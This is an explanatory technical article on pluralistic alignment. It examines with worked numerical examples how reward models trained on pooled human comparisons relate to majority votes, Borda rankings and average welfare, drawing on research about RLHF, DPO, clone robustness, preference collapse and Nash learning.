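# Whether pluralistic training targets converge with or trade off against majority preferences

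## What does it mean for pluralistic targets and majority preferences to converge or conflict?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word fragment from a very large body of writing. To make it an assistant, developers train it further on human judgments about which answers are better. People disagree in these judgments, over tone and length as much as over politics, but the usual procedure merges their judgments into one standard of a good answer for everyone.

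Pluralistic alignment is the research field that tries to preserve differences in what people prefer. A pluralistic training target is a training goal that does this by following the preferences of individual users, the preferences of groups, or the full range of opinion in a population. Most people still share some preferences, and training a model on such a target could make it satisfy those shared preferences better, worse, or about as well. Published results disagree about which happens. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a good deal of it comes from different definitions of "pluralistic" and "what most people prefer".

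### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three steps. Developers first teach the model to answer questions instead of merely continuing text. Then they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

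The preferences come as comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. To get from many such picks to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Given a prompt x, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a coin flip. A lead of one point means that A wins 73 percent of the time, a lead of two points 88 percent. Only the gap counts, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable, which amounts to making the following loss as small as possible on average:

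loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is large when the reward model puts the rejected answer ahead, and it shrinks as the chosen answer pulls away.

If 60 percent of the picks favor A, the best-fitting gap is about 0.41 points. The gap is the same whether everyone picks A six times in ten, or six people in ten always pick A and the other four never do. The method treats annotators as interchangeable, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), so it models a conflict of values as noise around one supposed common truth. Pooled training means fitting a single model to everyone's comparisons, with no record of who made them. Halpern and colleagues add that many developers discard even the 60 percent figure and keep only the majority's pick for each pair.

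The last step changes the language model itself. Researchers call it a policy, written π, when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is an answer drawn from the policy, π₀ is the model as it stood before this step, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the reasons for having a price at all: without it the policy could drift to texts on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

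The size of β also determines how much of a minority's preference survives. The best policy under this formula multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Suppose the two answers from before start out equally likely, and A scores 0.41 points higher. At β = 1 the policy produces A 60 percent of the time, which matches A's share of the picks. At β = 0.1 it produces A 98 percent of the time. If the split in the data came from a real division between people, the 40 percent who wanted B get it only 2 percent of the time.

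Rafailov and colleagues also found a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). One can calculate an answer's score from how much more likely the best policy is to produce it than the starting model was. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so it needs no separate reward model.

Preference training is now one part of a longer process. According to Lambert, it mostly handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, while another stage trains models on tasks whose results a program can verify. Disagreement between people therefore matters most on tasks without a verifiable answer.

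### Three pluralistic aims and a question about streets

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the field's terms for three ways a model could respect disagreement. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a stated perspective, such as a value, a school of thought or a culture. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

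Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a city should expand car-free streets. In their hypothetical public, 50 percent want to expand them broadly, 30 percent want to expand them with exemptions, and 20 percent want to keep current access. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all three positions. A steerable model might be told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, and the test is whether its answer follows that priority coherently. A distributionally pluralistic model, asked the question many times, favors broad expansion in 50 percent of its answers, expansion with exemptions in 30 percent, and current access in 20 percent.

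Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that these aims can conflict. In the street case, the view of the 20 percent appears in every Overton-style answer but in only one in five distributional ones. The aims also differ in how they relate to popular taste. Sorensen and colleagues point out that people tend to like assertive answers, which may work against Overton pluralism. A majority could prefer a confident statement of one view to a fair survey of three, even when the survey includes the view they hold.

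A pluralistic claim also has to specify which people it is about, because a model can match a population's overall preferences while misrepresenting every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani describe a hypothetical town with two groups of equal size, in which 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences correctly predicts an even split for the whole town but is off by 60 percentage points on each group.

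Wu and Bodhwani treat what a particular resident wants to hear about car-free streets as separate from the three aims. A system may predict her preferences perfectly without representing how the town divides, and one that matches the town's shares may well give her an answer she dislikes. The Stanford survey by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), likewise covers personalization and pluralism in separate sections. The methods overlap, though. A value profile, a description of what one person wants from a model's answers, can serve as the stated perspective that a steerable model follows. Several of the experiments that bear on majority preference also come from work on personalization. They test whether training for different people helps or harms general quality, but do not by themselves show whether a model represents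 a population.

### What "majority preference" can mean

The meaning of "majority preference" is also unsettled. In a slightly changed version of the example, 55 percent of residents favor broad expansion, 25 percent favor exemptions and 20 percent favor no change. Each group also values the other answers to some degree, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access |
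|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of residents | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 25% of residents | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 20% of residents | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Average over all residents | 6.25 | 8.1 | 3.0 |

Broad expansion beats each rival 55 to 45 in a head-to-head vote, which makes it the majority winner, or Condorcet winner. But expansion with exemptions has the highest average welfare, meaning how much people value the answer on average, because the majority loses little by it and everyone else gains a lot. Training a model to say "with exemptions" therefore goes against the majority vote but serves the public best as measured by average welfare.

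A majority winner may not exist. Halpern and colleagues note that a majority can prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, even when each person's preferences are consistent. Maximizing average welfare always selects an answer, barring ties, but it depends on how strongly people feel, which a choice between two answers does not record. The average is also only one way to combine people's welfare. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of welfare functions with a parameter for inequality aversion, ranging from the plain average to the welfare of the worst-off person. Ordinary preference training may match neither the majority vote nor average welfare. In the ideal case, it ranks answers by Borda score, the share of pairings with a random rival that an answer wins, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this can rank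 another answer above the majority winner.

Experimenters mostly use a different measure, a score on an aggregate preference benchmark, which grades answers by one shared standard. AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard grade what a language model writes, usually with another language model as the judge, and RewardBench grades reward models. These scores are popular because they are cheap to produce and comparable across models. But they don't count votes or measure welfare, so a benchmark result is evidence about majority preferences only to the extent that the benchmark's standard tracks what people want.

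### Convergence, trade-off and no effect

We can compare two models with the same starting point, one trained for a pluralistic target and the other by pooled training, by grading both on a common standard. Pluralistic targets and majority preferences converge if the pluralistic model scores higher and trade off if it scores lower. If the difference is within the noise, there is no effect. The comparison is informative only if the pluralistic model has also improved at its own aim. If it does worse on both, the training failed, and the result is little evidence about whether the goals conflict.

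Sorensen and colleagues call one model a Pareto improvement on another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Training for many profiles therefore produces a Pareto improvement if it serves those profiles better, even if the common score stays the same. In a trade-off, neither model is a Pareto improvement on the other, and someone has to decide how much gain on one objective makes up for a loss on the other.

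An observed loss shows only that one method, with one set of data, did worse on the common standard. A better method might have lost nothing. An experiment on a handful of trained models cannot show that no available model can do best on both, because that claim requires an argument about all possible policies.

Published studies report both convergence and conflict. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, trained a small model called Janus on 197,000 descriptions of what a user values, each placed in the system message, the instructions that come before the user's request. Janus scored 26.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 against 22.9 for LLaMA 3 8B Instruct, a general-purpose model of about the same size, and 20.9 against 17.9 on Arena-Hard. They interpreted this as convergence, because training on individual preferences had also improved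 alignment with the general public's. However, Janus was built on a different base model, Mistral 7B, so some of the lead may have other causes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight ways of personalizing preference models and found declines of up to 20 percent on tests of safety and reasoning. They call this trade-off a "personalization tax".

A position paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), responds to the objection that raw capability should come before personalization. It argues that these "are not competing objectives", because efficient methods add little overhead to a capable model and because, for many uses, adapting to the user is performance. The first reason doesn't settle the matter, since a method with little overhead can still lower a model's score. The second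 is stronger, but it replaces the common standard with the user's own, and a model can do better by one standard while doing worse by the other.

### Whose profile the model sees, and whose standard grades it

In the original street example, residents' views split 50, 30 and 20 percent. If we assume that each resident is satisfied only with an answer that matches their own view, a policy that always recommends broad expansion satisfies half the town. A model that matches the town's shares without information about who is asking satisfies only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 38 percent, because most of its minority answers go to people who don't want them. A conditioned policy, which receives the asker's profile and can tailor its answer, can satisfy everyone. Compared with always recommending broad expansion, matching the shares satisfies 12 percentage points fewer residents, while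 conditioning can satisfy 50 points more. Both approaches reflect the town's disagreement, and their results differ only because the conditioned policy has information about who is asking.

The street example exaggerates the effect by treating people as either fully content or not content at all, and real experiments give less clear results. Lee and colleagues trained versions of Janus on the same varied answers, with and without the profiles that had shaped them. On a test whose requests included profiles, the version trained with profiles scored 4.17 out of 5 and the version trained without them scored 4.01, so the profiles helped. But a version trained on generically helpful answers, also without profiles, scored only 3.88. It also scored lower on MT-Bench, at 7.41 out of 10 against 7.61 for the version trained on varied answers without profiles. Hiding the profiles did not produce the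 loss that the street example would suggest. The varied answers may have been better regardless of whom they suited.

The profile test, which Lee and colleagues built from existing benchmarks, has 921 items, each with its own user description and scoring guide, and the judge assesses whether the answer fits that user. AlpacaEval has no such descriptions, so a model could improve on the profile test and get worse on AlpacaEval, and the results would not conflict. But the difference between what the two tests reward can be small. When Lee and colleagues withheld the profiles from Janus and still graded its answers against the profile-specific guides, its score dropped only a little. This result alone doesn't show whether Janus had learned a default manner that suits many people or the profiles required little that a good general answer would not contain.

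With reward models the choice is harder to avoid. An ordinary reward model computes r(x, y) from a prompt and an answer. A personalized one computes r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user. A general benchmark doesn't specify u, so the experimenter must supply it. One method that Dong and colleagues compared trains on a mixture of two losses, one for the particular user and one for a generic user, so the generic user can serve as u. Another method trains a separate reward model on each person's comparisons alone. It has no generic setting, so its score on a general benchmark depends partly on how typical that person's tastes are.

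In one dataset that Dong and colleagues used, eight simulated users agree with the majority vote between 33 and 93 percent of the time. A reward model that perfectly reproduced the preferences of the user who agrees least would get 33 percent on a test scored against the majority vote, which is well below chance. That score would reflect the user's unusual taste rather than a lack of skill in the model. In another dataset, of human judgments on summaries of Reddit posts, the five annotators agreed with the majority between 81 and 87 percent of the time, which leaves far less room for an accurate personalized model to score badly. The declines that Dong and colleagues measured are harder to attribute to taste, because they were in safety and reasoning, where people have less reason to want different answers.

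## Does ordinary preference training follow the majority?

Pooled training follows the majority when there are only two answers to choose from, because the answer that more people prefer gets the higher score. With three or more answers, it can put first an answer that would lose a vote.

In this example, 100 people rank three answers to one prompt. Fifty-five rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats both B and C by 55 votes to 45, so it is the majority winner. B beats C by 100 votes to 0.

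Borda scores rank the answers differently. An answer's Borda score is the share of pairings it wins against randomly chosen rivals. A wins 55 percent of its pairings with each rival, so it scores 0.55. B wins 45 percent against A and 100 percent against C, which averages to 0.725. C wins 45 percent against A and none against B, which averages to 0.225. Pooled training ranks answers by these scores, so it puts B first.

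### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda order

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this happens whenever developers fit one Bradley-Terry reward model to the preferences of people who disagree. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons that cover all pairs of answers equally, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof.

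Write P(y over z) for the share of people who prefer answer y to answer z. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this share as σ(r(y) − r(z)). If the score r(y) rises a little, the loss on the pair y and z changes in proportion to the predicted share minus the true share. At the best-fitting scores no small change can reduce the total loss, so for each answer y these differences must cancel out:

sum over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over rivals z of P(y over z).

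Dividing the right-hand side by the number of rivals gives the Borda score of y, so the fitted model matches each answer's average win rate exactly.

To finish the proof, we show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. We count each answer's comparison with itself as a tie. This adds one half to both sides for every answer, so the Borda order doesn't change, and the sum now runs over the same list of answers for every y. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over that list, which is the win rate the model predicts for an answer with reward t. Since σ(t − r(z)) rises with t for every z, so does f. Of two answers, the one with the higher average win rate therefore has the higher reward.

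Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow for a penalty on large scores, which many developers add to keep the fit stable. The penalty adds a term that also rises with the score, so the order stays the same. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes the same argument without the penalty.

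In the example, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. They imply the following shares.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong share for every pair and the wrong winner for A against B. But A's predicted shares, 37 percent against B and 73 percent against C, average 55 percent, as the theorem requires. A single score per answer can't express these preferences. A narrowly beats both B and C, so B and C should have similar scores, but everyone prefers B to C, so their scores should be far apart. The fitted scores are a compromise that puts B ahead of A.

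Another way to compute an answer's Borda score is to add up the share of rival answers that each person ranks below it. B gets half a point from each of the 55 people who rank it second and a full point from each of the 45 who rank it first. A gets a full point from 55 people and nothing from the rest. B's total of 72.5 beats A's 55, so an answer that many people rank second can beat one that a narrow majority ranks first.

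Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated comparisons among answers numbered from 0 to 1. An answer below 0.8 was worth its number to everyone, while an answer at 0.8 or above was worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the other half. The learned scores closely tracked the Borda scores, which are much lower for these divisive answers than for answers just below 0.8, even though the divisive answers are worth more on average.

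Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 55 people who favor A pretend to like B least, B's score falls to 0.45, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins with 0.55. Paid annotators who never see each other's answers may be unlikely to coordinate like this, but the majority in this example would have to lie for A to win.

### Which rivals people see

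Including C helps B, because everyone prefers B to C and B therefore wins every comparison between them. Nobody ranks C first, but if it were removed, A would beat B.

How much C helps B depends on how often C appears. The "random rival" in the Borda score is drawn from the answers the developers collected, which are usually samples from a language model. Against C, B's win rate is 45 percentage points higher than A's. Against a copy of A or B, B's win rate is 5 points lower than A's. B therefore leads only if C makes up more than 10 percent of the samples, so the same 100 people, with the same opinions, can produce either winner depending on which answers were collected.

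Near-duplicates have the same kind of effect. Suppose the language model writes B in nine slightly different wordings and people are indifferent between them. A still wins 55 percent of every pairing. But each version of B is now compared mostly with other versions of B, which it beats half the time, so its score drops to 0.545 and A takes the lead.

Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a training method as robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very similar to an existing one barely changes the scores. They prove that standard Bradley-Terry training is not robust in this sense. This matters because language models tend to phrase the same few ideas in many ways, so the number of paraphrases of each idea in the data depends more on the model that wrote them than on human preference.

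Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Nine paraphrases of B would then share roughly the weight of one. In a case study on a single prompt, where language models both wrote the answers and stood in for annotators, adding clones changed the standard rewards significantly more than the weighted ones. Weighting makes the result stable but not majoritarian. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, B still wins. Developers also have to decide what counts as "close", and Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only relative to that choice.

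### Majority labels and majority cycles

Developers can make training follow the majority by keeping only the majority's pick for each pair, as many already do. The 55 to 45 vote for A over B then enters the data as a win for A. The theorem still applies, with 1 or 0 in place of each share, so an answer's Borda score becomes the share of head-to-head matchups it wins. Ranking answers this way is called the Copeland rule. A wins two matchups, B one and C none, so A comes first. A majority winner, if there is one, wins every matchup and so always comes first.

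The drawback is that a 51 to 49 split counts as much as a unanimous judgment. The change also requires more than one judgment per pair. If each pair has a single label from a randomly chosen person, the 55 to 45 split shows up as disagreement between the labels on similar pairs. A reward model that generalizes across those pairs should then learn something close to the original shares, and therefore the Borda order.

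Even Copeland's rule can't find a majority winner when majorities form a cycle, because none exists. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work through a case with three answers, in which two thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. This happens if a third of people rank them 1-2-3, a third 2-3-1 and a third 3-1-2. A two-thirds share corresponds to a score gap of log 2, about 0.69, so the three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08. But the gaps between any fixed scores add up to zero around a cycle, so no set of scores can fit all three shares.

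With evenly sampled pairs, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in each pair. Copeland's rule also produces a three-way tie. Chance variation in the data, or the starting model's habits, then determines which answer people get. Some methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, don't use scores and can settle on a mixture of answers.

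A majority winner can exist even when majority preferences contain a cycle, because the cycle may involve only answers that lose to the winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a winner must exist if there is no cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart cite a further proof from that paper that some cycle is nearly certain in a random model of preferences once the numbers are large. Cycles are a serious problem for a reward model that has to get every pair right, but a smaller one if only the best answer matters.

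Whether a cycle affects training also depends on the features the reward model uses to tell answers apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart split the avoidable part of the loss into two terms. The first comes from treating different answers as the same, and it shrinks as the features become more detailed. The second comes from preferences that no scores can fit. Their lower bound on this second term grows as the features become more detailed, because cycles appear that coarser features hid. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, the sum of the two terms was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

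### How a limited reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward model can score each answer independently. Under that assumption, pooled training always respects unanimity. If everyone prefers B to C, then B does at least as well as C against every other answer and also beats C itself, so B has the higher Borda score.

A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it computes every score from the same set of parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest such model, in which the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They proved that, for this model, Bradley-Terry training and a broad class of similar methods can rank one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second.

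Their construction is easier to follow if the features are length and warmth. Answer X has length 2 and warmth 1, Y has length 1 and warmth 1, and Z has 0 for both. Sixty percent of people like both qualities but care four times as much about warmth as about length, so they rank X over Y over Z. The other 40 percent care only about length and want less of it, so they rank Z over Y over X. The construction then adds a near-copy of each answer. The copy of Z is slightly shorter than Z, and warmer by half that amount. Everyone prefers it to Z, because the majority likes the added warmth more than it minds the lost length, and the minority wants a shorter answer.

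The reward model has one weight for length and one for warmth. X and Y differ only in length, and 60 percent of people prefer the longer one, so length gets a positive weight of about 0.27. With that weight, the differences in length explain the other comparisons as well as any scores could, so the best weight for warmth is zero. The copy of Z is shorter than Z, so it gets a lower score even though everyone prefers it. The comparison between Z and its copy can't correct this, because the two are so alike that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

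The same training also fails to reproduce the majority's ranking. Sixty percent of people share one complete ranking, and a weighted sum could reproduce it (with weights of 1 and 4, for instance), but the fitted reward does not. Ge and colleagues show that majority labels fix this second failure. Those labels don't fix the first, because no linear method that uses only which side won each vote can always respect unanimity.

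Ge and colleagues designed a rule that fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it chooses the answer with the most head-to-head wins among those that a linear reward could place there, and it never ranks an answer below one that everybody likes less.

These are proofs that failures can occur, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Developers often train the features together with the weights, which the linear proof does not cover. However, Halpern and colleagues cite later work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the failure to richer reward models. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear rewards that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than linear Bradley-Terry training on synthetic and real preference data. Finding an efficient version for large numbers of answers remains an open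 problem.

### From a small lead to near-certain output

How often people see each answer also depends on β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the example of 55 and 45 people, if all three answers start equally likely, the trained policy at β = 1 gives B about 55 percent of the time, A 33 percent and C 12 percent. At β = 0.1 it gives B 99.5 percent of the time and A, which a majority of people rank first, only about 0.5 percent.

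Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. In their simplest case, preferences split 51 to 49 between two answers. A policy that maximizes reward with no other constraint always gives the majority's answer, because it scores slightly higher. This happens even with a perfect reward model, so better preference data would not prevent it.

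The constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point softens the effect, but it also biases the policy toward answers the starting model already gave often. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A to B, the reward model has learned this exactly, and β = 1. If the starting model wrote B nine times as often as A, the trained policy still gives A only 14 percent of the time. Collapse can therefore favor the less popular answer if the starting model favored it strongly enough.

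Xiao and colleagues found such lopsidedness in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they sampled two responses to a prompt, the starting model was usually far more likely to write one than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and so shrinks as the text gets longer. This makes the finding hard to interpret as a loss of opinions. A model can express the same view in many ways, and the view's probability is the sum over all of them, so a very unlikely sentence may still express a common view.

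To avoid collapse, Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual constraint with a term that rewards variety, so that the best policy gives answers in the proportions the reward model implies. With three answers, these proportions can differ from the shares of people who prefer each one, because the reward model still fits one score per answer. In the running example, the policy would again give B 55 percent of the time, A 33 percent and C 12 percent, although 55 people rank A first, 45 rank B first and nobody ranks C first.

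### Bland compromise or majority rule?

Critics make two complaints about pooled training that seem to contradict each other. One is that it favors inoffensive answers. Halpern and colleagues describe the classic objection to Borda's rule, that answers everyone finds acceptable beat distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The other is that it favors the majority. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, write that a single reward model compresses many judgments into "a single majoritarian compromise", which can marginalize minority views. In the example of 55 and 45 people, the majority's choice and the compromise are different answers, so pooled training can't put both first.

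Each complaint is right under certain conditions. The majority wins when the data contain only two real options, because there is no middle option that could win by being broadly acceptable. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If most users come from richer families, most feedback is against including it, and training removes information that a poorer minority badly needs.

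A compromise can win when most people rank it fairly high, the data include enough weaker answers for it to beat, and the majority is small enough. In the running example, A would overtake B if the majority grew from 55 percent to more than two thirds. The more answers there are, the larger a majority must be to guarantee that its favorite wins. With ten equally common answers, a group can be sure its shared favorite wins only if it makes up more than 90 percent of people. That threshold comes from the worst case for the group, in which all its members rank the same compromise second, and everyone else ranks that compromise first and the group's favorite last.

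If developers keep only the majority's verdict on each pair of responses, an unrestricted reward model ranks first the response that wins a majority against every other, if there is one, no matter how attractive a compromise response is.

So the two complaints probably apply to different kinds of prompts. Tone, length and level of detail vary by degree, so a model can often find a compromise that nearly everyone accepts. A question about whether to include a topic, or which side of a dispute to take, may have only two serious answers, and in that case pooled training favors the larger group's answer. Strong optimization makes both outcomes more extreme because the model then gives the leading answer, whether it is a compromise or the majority's choice, almost every time.

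## Does pooled feedback serve the average person?

In the example of 55 and 45 people, pooled training puts B first even though A would win a vote. Whether this leaves people worse off depends on how much they value each answer. Suppose the 55 value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the 45 value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Average welfare is then 0.55 for A, 0.945 for B and 0.225 for C, so B is the best answer on average.

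But pooled training didn't pick B for that reason. If the 55 valued B at only 0.1, B's average would be 0.505, below A's. The 55 would still rank the answers A, B, C, and pooled training would still put B first.

### What inconsistent choices reveal

So far, everyone in the example has always chosen the answer they like better. Real people are less consistent, and their inconsistency carries information about how much they care. Someone who barely prefers A to B will sometimes pick B, while someone who strongly prefers A almost never will. We can model this by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to each person separately:

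P(a person picks A over B) = σ(k · (u(A) − u(B))).

Here u is the value the person places on an answer, from 0 to 1, and k is the precision of their choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a k of about 4.6 as an illustration. At that precision, a person choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the worst 1 percent of the time.

The 55 value A only 0.1 above B, so they pick A 61 percent of the time, while the 45 pick it 1 percent of the time. Overall, A gets about 34 percent of the choices, so B wins even if nobody sees C. If the 55 valued B at 0.1 instead, A would get 55 percent, so the noise in people's choices distinguishes two cases that have identical rankings.

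It also means that "the majority" can refer to most people, who still rank A above B, or to most of the recorded choices, which favor B. A would win most of the choices only if precision exceeded about 23, and a person that precise would pick the worst possible answer over the best about once in ten billion tries.

### Why equal win rates can hide unequal welfare

Noise in people's choices only partly reveals how strong their preferences are. In a hypothetical town, 19 percent of people value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 81 percent value A at 0 and B at 0.1. At a precision of 4.6, the small group picks A 99 percent of the time and the large group picks it 39 percent of the time, so choices split evenly overall. But A's average welfare is 0.19 and B's is 0.08. In a second town the two answers trade places, so choices still split evenly but B is worth more than twice as much as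 A on average. If each person makes one anonymous choice, a developer can't tell which town the data came from, however much data there is.

The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. The small group's preference is ten times as strong as the large group's, but it moves the chance of picking A only about four times as far from even (49 percentage points, compared with 11). Weak preferences therefore count for too much relative to their strength. If the curve were a straight line, each preference would count in proportion to its strength, and the win rate would reflect the difference in average welfare. Halpern and colleagues point out that the problem arises for any curve that isn't straight, including the step function that describes people who always pick the option they prefer.

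### How much welfare a method can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the welfare loss with a quantity called distortion. It is the highest average welfare any policy could achieve divided by the average welfare of the policy a training method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that in some population it achieves only half the highest possible average welfare. In the running example, a method that chose A would fall short by a factor of 0.945/0.55, or 1.72.

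They prove that if each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/4) / (σ(k) − 1/2)

when there are many possible answers. The numerator is the slope of the choice curve for very weak preferences, and the denominator is its average slope up to the strongest possible preference. The ratio therefore measures how much more a unit of weak preference can count than a unit of strong preference. At a precision of about 4.6 it is 2.34, and for high precision it is roughly k/2. The proof uses a population much like the first town. A small minority badly wants one special answer, everyone else slightly prefers all the others, and every pair splits evenly, so the method can't identify the special answer except by guessing.

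Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit exactly. It extends an older voting rule called maximal lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each answer, and we can compare two lotteries by drawing an answer from each and checking how many people prefer the first. On average, at least half of people prefer the maximal lottery's answer to any other lottery's. If one answer beats every other answer head to head, the maximal lottery always gives that answer. In the cycle of two-thirds majorities described earlier, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

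To apply the idea to a language model, developers train a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. They then train the policy against opponents generated from its own successive versions. The policy is rewarded for answers that people are predicted to prefer to the opponent's, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

At the end of training, the Nash policy wins at least half the choices against any rival policy, including the one with the highest average welfare. Because the two slopes differ by a factor of 2.34, no policy can win half the choices against a rival whose average welfare is more than 2.34 times its own. The Nash policy is therefore guaranteed at least 1/2.34 of the highest average welfare.

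The second step also applies to any single answer that wins most of the choices against every rival. When people choose with this much noise, following the majority of their choices lowers average welfare by at most a factor of 2.34. This limit disappears as choices become error-free, because 51 people who hardly care can then outvote 49 who care a great deal.

Under Gölz and colleagues' bounds, the methods compare as follows at a precision of about 4.6. With a drift penalty, the comparison is with the best policy that stays equally close to the starting model.

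| Method | Worst-case distortion without a drift penalty | Worst-case distortion with a drift penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.34, the best possible | 2.34, the best possible |
| RLHF | above 2.34, at most 5.5 | can grow exponentially with precision |

These are worst cases, and RLHF can do better than Nash learning in some populations. In the running example with error-free choices, RLHF picks B, which has the higher welfare, while Nash learning picks A, the majority winner.

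RLHF can also favor a compromise that is worse on average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes three equal groups of readers. The first values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but pooled training ranks medium ones highest. Whether a compromise is good for people depends on how much they like it. In the running example, B was good because the majority valued it at 0.9.

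Shirali and colleagues also estimated how often changing the mix of answers in the comparisons could change the pooled ranking, even though the mix has no effect on average welfare. They used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys, treated the response options as answers, and inferred how much political groups valued each one. A different mix could change the ranking in 306 questions and the top option in 136.

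### When the drift penalty makes things worse

The exponential result in the table comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model writes. Suppose 96 percent of people value answer D at 0.2, E at 0 and F at 1, while the other 4 percent value E at 1 and both D and F at 0. F makes up 98 percent of the answers in the comparison data, so people mostly compare D and E with F rather than with each other. At a precision of 4.6, D beats F 4.4 percent of the time, while E beats F 4.9 percent of the time because the small group almost always picks E. E therefore gets a higher score than D, although D would beat E 69 percent of the time in a direct comparison.

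This does no harm if the policy can switch to F, which almost everyone likes best. But if the starting model almost never writes F, the drift penalty outweighs the benefit of switching, and only D and E remain as options. Training then moves the policy toward E, whose average welfare is 0.04, compared with 0.19 for D. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially as precision rises. If developers choose the two answers in a pair jointly rather than independently, the loss has no upper limit.

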